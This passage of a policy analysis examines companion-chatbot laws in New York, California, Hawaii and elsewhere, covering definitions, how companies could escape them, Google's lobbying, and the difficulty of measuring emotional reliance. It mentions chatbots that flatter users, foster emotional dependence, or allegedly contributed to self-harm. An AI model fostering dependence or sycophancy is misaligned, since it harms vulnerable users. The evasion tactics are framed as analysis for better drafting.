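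Despite its name, S9051B does not require a relationship for a system to be covered, since "ongoing" and "adaptive" describe a ten-minute conversation as well as a ten-month one. Relationships matter in the law's restrictions, which forbid operators from offering a list of features, many of them relational, to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The impersonal assistant would be covered, but if it had none of the listed features, its operator would have nothing to remove and no need to check ages under this law.

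The list of features therefore largely determines what the law covers, as a relational definition does elsewhere. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". If the list includes things that almost every chatbot does, such as offering an opinion, the relational part of the law will exclude very few chatbots.

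### The argument over coverage

Fraser and colleagues argue that legislators should cover general assistants because many of the most dramatic cases of harm have involved them. The Assembly committee's April 2026 analysis supports this, listing 18 cases in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. Twelve involved ChatGPT, one involved Gemini, and five involved Character.AI, Chai or Nomi, so a law restricted to companion apps would not have covered most of the cases.

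The list has four times as many cases for ChatGPT as for Character.AI, but this does not show that general assistants are more dangerous to each user. ChatGPT has roughly 40 times as many users (800 million against 20 million, according to figures from Fraser and colleagues and the committee's 2025 analysis), so Character.AI has about ten times as many cases per user. The numbers are far too small, and too dependent on press reports and lawsuits, to establish a rate, but they are compatible with companion apps being riskier. At least three of the ChatGPT cases involve help with planning an attack, which may have had nothing to do with a relationship with the chatbot.

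The Business Council of New York State makes the opposite case in its May 2026 memo against S9051, which lists ordinary tools that the definition would cover, including reading and language-learning apps, accessibility tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The Council also objects that the bill has no exemption for education, and warns that poorer pupils, who may use these tools in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew them.

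Legislators addressed some of the council's other objections by dropping both a ban on chatbots using words such as "I" and "me" and a right for individuals to sue, but they kept the definition and added no provision for education. The memo probably overstates the effect of being covered, since a reading app without any of the banned features could continue unchanged. But its concern about education is sound, because a tutor that remembers which pupil finds reading stressful may be using personal information that the law restricts, and the exemptions offer little protection.

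Exempting whole types of product can also leave risky ones unregulated. The campaign group Tech Oversight withdrew its support for SB 243 partly because of late exemptions for video games and smart speakers, according to the September 2025 Assembly analysis. The group said chatbots in games were already interacting with children in troubling ways. California limited both exemptions, so they do not apply to game characters that can discuss self-harm or smart speakers that sustain a relationship. Limits like these are better than excluding products by their main purpose, because people can come to rely on a chatbot whatever its maker built it for.

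The best reason for covering general assistants is that much emotional use happens on products people first opened for something else. An exemption based on how a product is marketed ignores that use. The Business Council's objection is strongest where coverage imposes heavy duties on every use of a product, including uses unrelated to companionship.

### Guidance, enforcement and company statements

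Regulators have said little about which products the definitions cover. The Business Council wrote in May that New York's attorney general had not yet issued regulations under the 2025 law or had a chance to enforce it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation by 30 October that applied the new law to a named product. The attorney general, Letitia James, can now write rules for the new law. Her office worked closely on the original bill, according to a New York State Senate announcement, so she may be inclined to read the law broadly.

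In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a joint letter about sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs to makers of both general assistants and companion apps, according to the AB 1988 analysis. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the makers of Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi. The attorneys general saw a shared risk, but their letter did not interpret any companion law. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer protection laws, ABC News reports, so the court may never have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

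OpenAI has come close to accepting that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under California law. In August 2026 it endorsed SB 1119, which uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. O'Leary's statement discusses the bill almost entirely in terms of ChatGPT, and says that legislators had tried to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". Legislators would have had little need to do this if the bill did not apply to ChatGPT. But O'Leary never calls ChatGPT a companion chatbot, and OpenAI could still dispute the label in court.

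## How can a company stay outside a relational definition?

A company can often avoid a relational definition by making a small change to its chatbot, which may leave users just as attached to it. Most of the methods are inferred from the wording of the laws, because enforcement has barely begun. In the best-documented case, a company instead tried to change a definition before it became law.

### Calling it a productivity tool

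Intent tests and purpose-based exclusions both depend partly on how a company describes its product. New York's section 1700 excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. A company that makes an AI companion could rename it an "accountability coach", advertise it beside calendar apps and write its design documents to match.

Lawyers already give milder advice along these lines. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) suggested that companies consider limiting what their chatbots can do, or clearly documenting that the chatbots' main purpose is customer service or technical support. In California, only the first suggestion is likely to help much, because the state's exclusion depends on how people use a bot. In New York, documentation might be enough, unless the company's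 own records showed that it had designed the coach to keep lonely people talking.

### Dropping one behaviour out of three

A company can escape New York's three-part behaviour test by removing any one of the listed behaviours. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) copies the whole test.

The unprompted emotional questions are the easiest to remove, since a line in the system prompt could forbid them. The chatbot could still write "I thought about you all day", which is a statement rather than a question. The company could also offer a daily check-in that users switch on themselves, and argue that the user had prompted every question that followed. A court might reject that argument, but the statement is harder to fit into the definition. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner made people attached, and removing the questions would not change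 that manner.

The GUARD Act substitute is harder to escape in this way because a system meets the definition if it has any one of the listed features. A company that removed the persona would still have to remove the expressions of affection.

### Resetting the memory, or keeping it somewhere else

An app that deleted everything overnight would not meet New York's memory criterion, and perhaps not California's test either. This is worse for the company than dropping the questions, because users notice when a companion forgets them. But the harm may be smaller than legislators expect, since warmth alone made participants in the same trial feel known.

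A company might keep one conversation open for years and claim there was no earlier session to remember. This probably wouldn't work under New York's wording, which covers information about prior "interactions" as well as sessions.

A separate app could also hold the memory, storing a summary of the user's life and adding it to each new chat. The companion's maker could then say that its own system retains nothing. If the maker had chosen the memory service and connected it by default, a court would probably treat the two as one system. The maker's argument is stronger if users supply their own file of memories.

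New York's law for minors restricts the use of personal information, regardless of who stores it. However, the New York State Senate's text covers only information "acquired from the user" in a previous session or more than twelve hours earlier. If a 15-year-old uploads the same diary every evening, the chatbot has arguably acquired it that evening, so the restriction may not apply.

### Letting someone else create the persona

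A platform can supply a blank character builder and let users create an AI girlfriend themselves. Under an intent test, the platform would argue that it had designed a writing tool. That argument is weak under California's relational capacity test, because the finished character can meet a user's social needs no matter who wrote it.

When an outside developer builds the companion, it can be unclear who has the duties. Hawaii's act defines an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" a companion to the public, where the bill as introduced said "or" instead of "and". If a small studio builds a companion and a large platform offers it, each could claim to meet only half of the definition. A court could well decide that the studio made the companion available by supplying it to the platform, but the wording is open to dispute. The act also protects the developer of the underlying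 model from liability for a companion that someone else builds on it, and an app store does not become an operator merely by providing access.

Model developers have a reasonable case for protection, since they may know nothing about the romance app. But Aidgentic, a small company that builds AI tools for other businesses, told Hawaii's legislators that operators like itself cannot fix safety flaws in models they rent, and that liability should fall on the model developers.

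### Companions without an operator

Some companions may have no operator. A user can download a model with open weights, which anyone may copy, add a persona that a stranger posted on a forum, and run both on a home computer that also stores the companion's memory. The companion may meet every part of New York's behaviour test, but no company is providing it.

Someone who publishes a download could count as a provider if the download is a finished companion with a chat window. They are much less likely to count as one if it is only a text file describing a character, or bare model weights, which have no interface.

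This gap is less serious for one of the main worries about companions. Fraser and colleagues argue that regulators should confront the power that providers gain by controlling intimacy on a large scale. A provider can't raise the price of a model that runs on a user's own computer, or change its personality overnight. However, nobody will respond if the user becomes suicidal, and a teenager can install the model without an age check.

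### Google and the exemption for embedded chatbots

In September 2026 NPR published an investigation of how Google had helped to draft state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions from them. By March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had already compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

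When Hawaii senators introduced SB 3001 in January, the bill covered any publicly available system that "primarily simulates human conversation", including one integrated into another product. Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) used the same phrase about conversation. But the Hawaii State Legislature's first version also exempted any feature within other software that was not itself a conversational service. The bill therefore seemed to cover and exempt the same products even before Google testified.

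Google's testimony of 10 February is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google supported the bill but asked legislators to remove the words about integrated systems. It said the bill should not cover, for example, Google Maps or the use of Gemini to summarise documents in Google Docs. Removing the words would settle the contradiction in favour of the exemption. Google made several other requests, most of which appeared in the Hawaii State Legislature's next draft.

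| Google's request | Next Senate draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the words covering systems integrated into other products | Removed; exemption for embedded features kept | Exemption gone, but New York's three-part test now applies |
| Stop counting guests without accounts as users | Changed as requested | Changed as requested |
| Remind minors every three hours, not every hour, that they are talking to AI | Changed as requested | Hourly, unless a notice stays on screen |
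| Drop a required protocol for preventing self-harm content | Dropped | Not restored, though a protocol for responding to suicidal users remains |
| Drop the clause making violations an unfair or deceptive practice | Kept | Kept, without a right for individuals to sue |

The match does not prove that Google caused each change. Google had pointed out, for example, that a three-hour interval would be consistent with existing laws in California and New York. The Senate also added limits on using children's data for advertising, which Google had not requested.

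Google's examples are fair. Nobody forms a relationship with a document summary, and Bos (2026), testifying for the trade group NetChoice, similarly objected that the definition could cover products with no plausible risk. But the exemption depended on where a chatbot appeared, regardless of what it did. In testimony that the Hawaii State Legislature published in March, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance pointed out that it would exempt Snapchat's My AI, which remembers earlier conversations and sits at the top of teenagers' chat lists. Another witness said that it would exempt Gemini altogether, but this probably overstates the exemption, because the separate Gemini app is itself a conversational service.

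The final law does not include the exemption. Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) records that negotiators replaced "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" throughout the bill in late April. Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*). Being inside Snapchat no longer exempts My AI, but the law does not cover it if it never asks an unprompted emotional question.

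The change excluding guests may help companies more than the one on embedded chatbots would have. Google had said companies could meet the bill's requirements only for people who were logged in. The final act defines a user as someone with an account or profile, and a companion as a system that simulates a relationship with a user. A company could offer a companion without accounts, store its memory in the visitor's browser, and argue that it has no users.

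Elsewhere, the bills mostly succeeded. Tobey and colleagues' September list of states with companion laws includes five of the six states, all but Arizona. Google's representative supported Nebraska's bill at a February hearing (Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026)). That bill looked likely to die in committee, but legislators put a chatbot act into a bill on farm data, which the governor approved in April (Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026)).

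Google supports some regulation. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules to protect minors, including disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a ban on gamified rewards. The company told Hawaii's legislators that it had already built Gemini to avoid simulating human-like relationships with users under 18. Such rules would cost Google less than they would cost a companion start-up.

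### When escaping the law is what legislators wanted

A company that drops a risky feature to avoid a law may have done what the law was meant to achieve. The term "evasion" is useful only when a product falls outside the definition but still poses the risk. If a statute covered apps that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and every app stopped doing it, the statute would have worked even though no company had to carry out the duties it imposed.

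Under Hawaii's act, a covered operator must refer suicidal users to crisis services and must not let its companion discourage minors from ending a conversation. If a companion app stops asking unprompted emotional questions, it falls outside the act's definition and its operator no longer has either duty, even if users still confide in the app every night. Even if the questions were harmful, removing them does not help a user in crisis.

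Removing a feature can also make a product less safe. A companion that deletes its memory every night has no record that its user described a suicide plan yesterday. And a company may replace the feature with something that has the same effect, such as having the companion flatter users instead of asking them questions.

ByteDance's approach in China is closer to compliance. It advised users to leave Doubao for its companion app, which the rules more clearly cover.

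New York's law for minors mostly avoids the problem because it restricts relational features without using them to decide which chatbots it covers. An operator that removes the emotional questions complies with that restriction but is still subject to all the others.

### Gaming a compute threshold

Companies can also get around compute thresholds, and dropping below one is almost never a form of compliance, because the computation itself harms no one. If a developer reaches the same dangerous capability with less training compute, the danger is unchanged.

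Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way to do this. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. By the usual rules of thumb:

Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1 × 10^23 FLOP

Even if a regulator counts both steps, the total is about 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, roughly a sixth of the EU threshold. The small model will not match its teacher at everything, but it may still have the ability that worries regulators.

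A company may be able to add a dangerous skill to someone else's model by fine-tuning it, while staying far below the EU's one-third limit. Developers can also shift effort from training to inference.

Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary system all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures, or to detect developers avoiding a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting training across reporting boundaries. Cloud companies can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested this against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months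 to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

Evading a relational definition takes less skill than evading a capability definition, but it is easier to detect. A developer can hide a training run inside a data centre, while an investigator can open a companion app and check whether it asks about her feelings. Such checks still require staff. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, but the final act does not include that funding.

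### Drafting against evasion

Legal tests based on how people actually use a product are the best answer to relabelling. If California's attorney general can show that people use an "accountability coach" for companionship, the product's name does not matter. But a company may have to examine intimate conversations to learn whether the law covers it, and it has an incentive not to look.

A test of likely effects would avoid some of that. The Young People's Alliance asked Hawaii to replace a ban on techniques "intended to" foster emotional dependency with one on techniques that "would reasonably" foster it, because a chatbot designed only to be helpful can have the same effect. Legislators dropped that ban, but they removed "knowingly or intentionally" from a rule against presenting a chatbot as professional mental health care after the consumer protection office warned that intent would be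 hard to prove (the same file includes the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026)).

An operator may also avoid Hawaii's protections for minors by never asking users' ages, because the protections apply when it knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is a minor. New York instead prohibits the listed features unless the operator has checked that the user is not a minor.

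Legislators can base an exemption on both where a feature sits and what it does. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed to exempt a feature within other software only if it was not designed for emotional companionship or dependence, was not a conversational AI service and was not part of a social media platform. Under that wording, Google Maps would stay exempt but My AI would not. Colorado's governor signed the bill on 29 May, according to Fox and Shah's *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (2026).

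Under New York's law for minors, a court must also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would prevent recovery. Each company can then owe the full amount. This rule would apply to a parent company that put its companion app in a subsidiary with no assets for that purpose. An independent studio building on a rented model would fall outside it, because the studio and the model's provider are not affiliates.

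The same law lets the attorney general add any design feature that simulates companionship to the restricted list. That power would work well against companies that replace questions with statements, although a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and a regulation takes months. Fraser and colleagues would go further and impose an open-ended duty of care on companion providers. A company could not escape that duty by removing a single listed feature, but legislators would still have to define who counts as a companion provider.

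Duties on distributors could partly make up for missing operators. Colorado's amendment would also count anyone who "offers" a conversational service to a consumer as an operator, which would close the gap between the studio and the platform. Legislators could also require app stores and model-hosting sites to check ages before supplying anything labelled as a companion. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a general model, because its host cannot tell whether someone downloading it wants a companion or a translation tool. No duty on distributors would affect the copies people already have.

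## Can memory, persistence and emotional reliance be measured well enough to trigger a duty?

A regulator can measure memory and persistence well enough for most purposes, because they are product features that anyone with an account can test for. Emotional reliance is harder to measure because it is a state of the user, which appears only once people use the product and differs from one person to the next. On a service as large as ChatGPT, even a good detector would probably be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

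How accurate a measurement must be, and how soon it must be available, depends on what the law uses it for. A measurement used to determine which products the law covers has to be available before release or soon after. It can come later if it is used to determine when a company must step in to help a particular user, but it has to be right about that person.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector can test for memory by telling a chatbot that her dog is sick, logging out, and checking the next day whether it has retained this. She can leave the account idle for a week to see whether the app messages her, or keep typing for three hours to see whether it limits the session. The company can answer the same questions from its code before release.

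Companies try out different versions on different users, so one user's account may not be typical. Memory also comes in degrees, though a saved note about a nut allergy and a running summary of someone's marriage both carry information between sessions. Legislators can deal with most of these complications by drafting carefully.

Behaviour is harder to check than settings because a language model does not respond the same way every time. Suppose a chatbot asks an unprompted emotional question, one of New York's three criteria, in one conversation out of 50. An inspector who held 20 conversations would have a 33% chance of seeing it, and she would need about 150 for a 95% chance. New York's law also does not specify whether one in 50 is often enough to count.

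Software can play the user in test conversations with a chatbot. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users, and used a language model to score them. Human experts agreed with the automated scores in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* describes a similar test, built from real counselling conversations, that checks whether replies shift coping and decision-making from the user to the model. Its designers stress that they are not diagnosing users. Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot encourages reliance, but they cannot measure whether real users become reliant.

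### Questionnaires, usage statistics and classifiers

The most direct way to measure reliance is to ask people about it. The LLM-D12 questionnaire, cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), already distinguishes dependence on a chatbot for tasks from emotional dependence on it as a relationship. Questionnaires work reasonably well in research, where people have little reason to hide anything. But if a high score locked users out of their companion app, many would learn to answer differently.

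OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint research with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

Usage statistics are exact, and a company can collect them easily without reading anyone's conversations. In that joint research, people who used ChatGPT the most tended to be lonelier and more dependent. But a company cannot tell from hours of use alone whether someone is a programmer at work or a person who cannot sleep without talking to a companion. It would also overlook someone who spends only ten minutes a day with a chatbot but no longer confides in anybody else.

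Classifiers are programs that label the content of conversations. Many are now ordinary language models given a description of a behaviour, perhaps with a few examples, and asked whether a message shows it. A classifier could distinguish the programmer from the person who cannot sleep, but it would have to read both people's messages.

### Fourteen signs of overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues tested such classifiers on real companion chats in November 2026. They first had to define overreliance. When people use AI to make decisions, researchers can say someone relied on it too much if they accepted a wrong answer. Emotional support has no wrong answer to check against, and any limit on the amount of support would be arbitrary. The team therefore judged reliance by qualities such as compulsion and exclusivity, not by its amount.

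The researchers used conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. After removing 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, they had 114 left, from 110 people. From earlier studies they compiled a list of 14 behaviours, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified. They also compiled a list of 35 harms.

Three to five people labelled each transcript independently. Their median agreement on the 14 behaviours was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about whether a user was returning to the chatbot compulsively (0.53).

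At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts and in 9.8% of users' messages. This does not mean that nearly two-thirds of users were overreliant. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion, which included asking it about its life as a spy. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

The labellers found harm linked to the chatbot in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. Harm often occurred alongside signs of overreliance, but some of that overlap comes from how the categories are defined, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment".

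The researchers then tested three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, as detectors. They scored each detector with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version met both their minimum score of 0.70 and a second requirement for balanced performance. Claims that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs were among the easiest to detect, with a score of 0.957.

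No version detected compulsive return or users saying that they did not need to talk to anyone else. Both are close to the core of what the researchers mean by overreliance, but the first appeared only once in the data and the second only five times, so good results were unlikely. Compulsive return is also hard to see in a short record, and half of the 63 people whose transcripts had usable timestamps had a chat history covering a few hours or less.

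The detectors would probably do worse in a real product. For each behaviour, the researchers tested many versions and reported the one that did best on the same data, which tends to overstate performance. They also removed the role-play transcripts by hand, whereas a company would need software that could tell a user's own despair from a fictional character's.

### What OpenAI's percentages count

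The best-known figures on emotional reliance come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03% of messages. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

The percentages are easy to mix up because OpenAI also gave 0.15% as the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. Fraser and colleagues report the 0.15% as a share of interactions, but OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages.

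A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected over a longer period. The share over a year would still be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of attachment every week, but it could approach 7.8% if they were different people each week. The published figure does not distinguish long attachments, which are probably more worrying, from those that pass in a week.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate of attachment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new estimate. By September the total had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same 0.15% would now be at least 1.5 million people, but the share may have changed because OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models since it made the estimate.

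Figures for emotional use are far higher. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, cites a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with their mental health. These are shares of conversations and survey respondents, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users. They also don't contradict that figure, because asking for advice is not dependence. But a law triggered by "emotional use" could reach a hundred times as many people as one triggered by heightened attachment.

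### Scores for the model's replies

OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance before release, but these tests measure the model's replies, not the state of its users. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 in August 2025 and 0.976 after an October update. The score is the share of replies that another language model judged to comply with OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI built the test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so 0.976 does not mean that 2.4% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encourage dependence.

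Even experts disagree about what a good reply is. When clinicians rated replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Different tests of the same model can also give opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on a prepared test of emotional reliance, but better in live use. The prepared test consists mostly of very long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly, while the live measurements come from real users. If a duty depended on the score, the choice of test could determine whether the duty applied.

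OpenAI has since added to these tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists mental health tests with simulated users designed to be difficult.

### Why most flags would be wrong

When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are overreliant, and a classifier flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would correctly flag about 1.1 million users and wrongly flag about 8 million. These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers possible signs of attachment, not confirmed cases, and its post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its own system.

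Overreliant users: 800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million

Correct flags: 1.2 million × 90% ≈ 1.1 million

False flags: 798.8 million × 1% ≈ 8 million

Share of flags that are correct: 1.08 ÷ (1.08 + 7.99) ≈ 12%

The classifier would also miss 120,000 overreliant users. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. Specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86% for half the flags to be correct.

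The same classifier would work much better on a product where overreliance was common. If 10% of a companion app's one million users were overreliant, it would correctly flag 90,000 people and wrongly flag 9,000, so 91% of its flags would be right. The 10% is also invented, but the comparison suggests individual detection is more practical for companion apps than for general assistants.

A second check would reduce false flags. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated signs. If a second check of the flagged ChatGPT users were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 970,000 correct flags and 80,000 false ones would remain. In practice, the errors would often repeat. For example, a novelist who drafts love scenes with ChatGPT would look just as attached the following week.

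The problem also affects the test results of Nguyen and colleagues. Their test sets contained one real example for every four other messages, and they warn that the scores do not measure how precise a detector would be at natural rates. Suppose a detector tested on 100 real examples and 400 other messages found 80 of the real examples, and 80% of its flags were correct. It would have wrongly flagged 20 of the 400 other messages, or 5%.

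In the full data, about 1.4% of users' messages showed signs of emotional dependence. In 10,000 messages, the detector would correctly flag about 112 and wrongly flag about 493, so only 19% of its flags would be right. It might do somewhat better in practice, because half of the test messages without signs of dependence were deliberately difficult.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens after the detector flags someone. If ChatGPT suggested a break to eight million people who didn't need one, most would ignore it. If it locked their accounts or contacted their families, the harm could easily exceed any harm the detector prevented.

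### Reading intimate conversations to find dependence

A company that has to find dependent users must use software to scan everyone's conversations, though the great majority of users are not dependent. The company usually holds those conversations already, but the software adds a judgement about the user's mental state, and most of those judgements could be wrong. A court in a custody dispute might order the company to hand over any stored label such as "emotionally dependent".

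Nguyen and colleagues treated this material cautiously even though their participants had consented. They ran every model on their own machines, sent nothing to outside AI companies and paraphrased the messages they reported. A company could also run its detectors in-house, but its users may not have agreed to the analysis.

OpenAI already keeps some records of this kind. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that spans several conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

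The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. Covering reliance would probably require longer records, since a pattern of dependence may take months to appear. That would conflict with the aim of limiting what a chatbot remembers, as New York does for minors with its twelve-hour rule.

China's Interim Measures require providers to identify users who are in distress or using a service excessively. A provider can detect excessive use by tracking time spent, but it can usually detect distress only by analysing what people write. The duty applies to services the rule already covers, so China does not need to measure users' distress to decide whether a service is a companion. However, the duty does make providers monitor their users closely, and it exposes them to the same problem of false flags.

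A less intrusive approach is to estimate how common reliance is without identifying anyone. A company could run a classifier on a random sample of conversations with names removed, then adjust the result for the classifier's known error rates. A regulator could use that estimate to decide whether a whole product needed more scrutiny.

But when reliance is rare, a small error in the classifier's assumed specificity can greatly distort the estimate. In the ChatGPT example, if the company believed the specificity was 99% when it was really 98.9%, it would report a rate of 0.26% when the true rate was 0.15%. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures it reports. A legal threshold of 0.2% would therefore be unworkable for a service like ChatGPT, though a threshold of 5% might be practical for a companion app.

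### Vulnerability that develops during use

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that identifying vulnerable people in advance cannot fully replace this monitoring, because some vulnerabilities emerge through continuing interaction with the chatbot. Laws often assume stable categories of vulnerable people, such as children or people with disabilities. A form or age check on the first day would miss someone who belongs to none of these categories but who can begin with a practical question, find the answers comforting, reveal more, and eventually depend on the chatbot.

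Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users of the companion app Soulmate described its closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. They could not have been vulnerable to that loss before they had the relationship. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, one user told a chatbot they had not realised how lonely they were until they started talking to it. It is less clear that the relationship created this vulnerability, since the user may have been lonely all along.

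Screening for loneliness would not solve the problem either. Fraser and colleagues report from psychological research that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense engagement with a chatbot. They regard everyone as vulnerable to different degrees, depending on their relationships and circumstances.

This argument is strong against laws that protect only fixed groups. It also helps explain why Teo and colleagues consider the EU AI Act a poor fit for companion harms, which develop over time and within a relationship. But it does not make advance rules useless. Age is still a sensible basis for some protections, even if it misses many adults. Researchers can also find out which designs make attachment more likely, as Kirk and colleagues did by varying warmth, even though nobody can predict which users will grow attached.

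### Compute is easier to count

Training compute avoids nearly all of these difficulties, since counting arithmetic operations doesn't require reading private conversations, and it is far more dependable than any measure of emotional reliance.

Compute is a very weak proxy for relational harm. It was nearly identical for every chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a regulator could not have used it to predict which ones would make people more attached.

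Memory is almost as easy to check, but it mattered much less than warmth in that trial. A regulator can score warmth before release by testing how a chatbot behaves. Those scores are less exact than a count of operations, since human experts and automated judges still disagree in perhaps one case out of six. But they measure something much closer to the harm, so the lower precision is probably acceptable for deciding which products a law should cover.

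## What do these laws require, and do the duties fit the risk?

Companion laws most often require a notice that the chatbot is software and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. Neither requirement does much about the relationship itself. Newer laws in New York and California go further by restricting the features that encourage attachment, but only to protect children. China restricts some of these features for adults too.

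### Notices and reminders

All twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require providers to tell users they are talking to AI. New York's 2025 law requires this notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, according to Fraser and colleagues. In California, providers must notify adults only when a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Washington also requires providers to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human.

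With three hours between notices, someone who role-plays for up to an hour at a time, like one of the users Guo and colleagues interviewed, could talk to a companion for years and see only the opening notice.

Most users already know they are talking to a machine, so forgetting this is unlikely to be why they become attached. Two experiments suggest that reminding them changes little.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that tried to win their support for a policy. Their support rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale if they saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and by 12.6 points if they did not. Almost 98% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. The label also did not detectably change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did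 reduce its influence, so a notice's effect may depend on what it discloses.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is more relevant to attachment. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A plain AI notice changed none of the perceptions they measured. Stronger warnings about the chatbot's sycophancy made people think it less objective, but they still felt just as understood, validated and cared for. Neither experiment followed people who were already attached to a companion, so the effect of repeated reminders on them is unknown.

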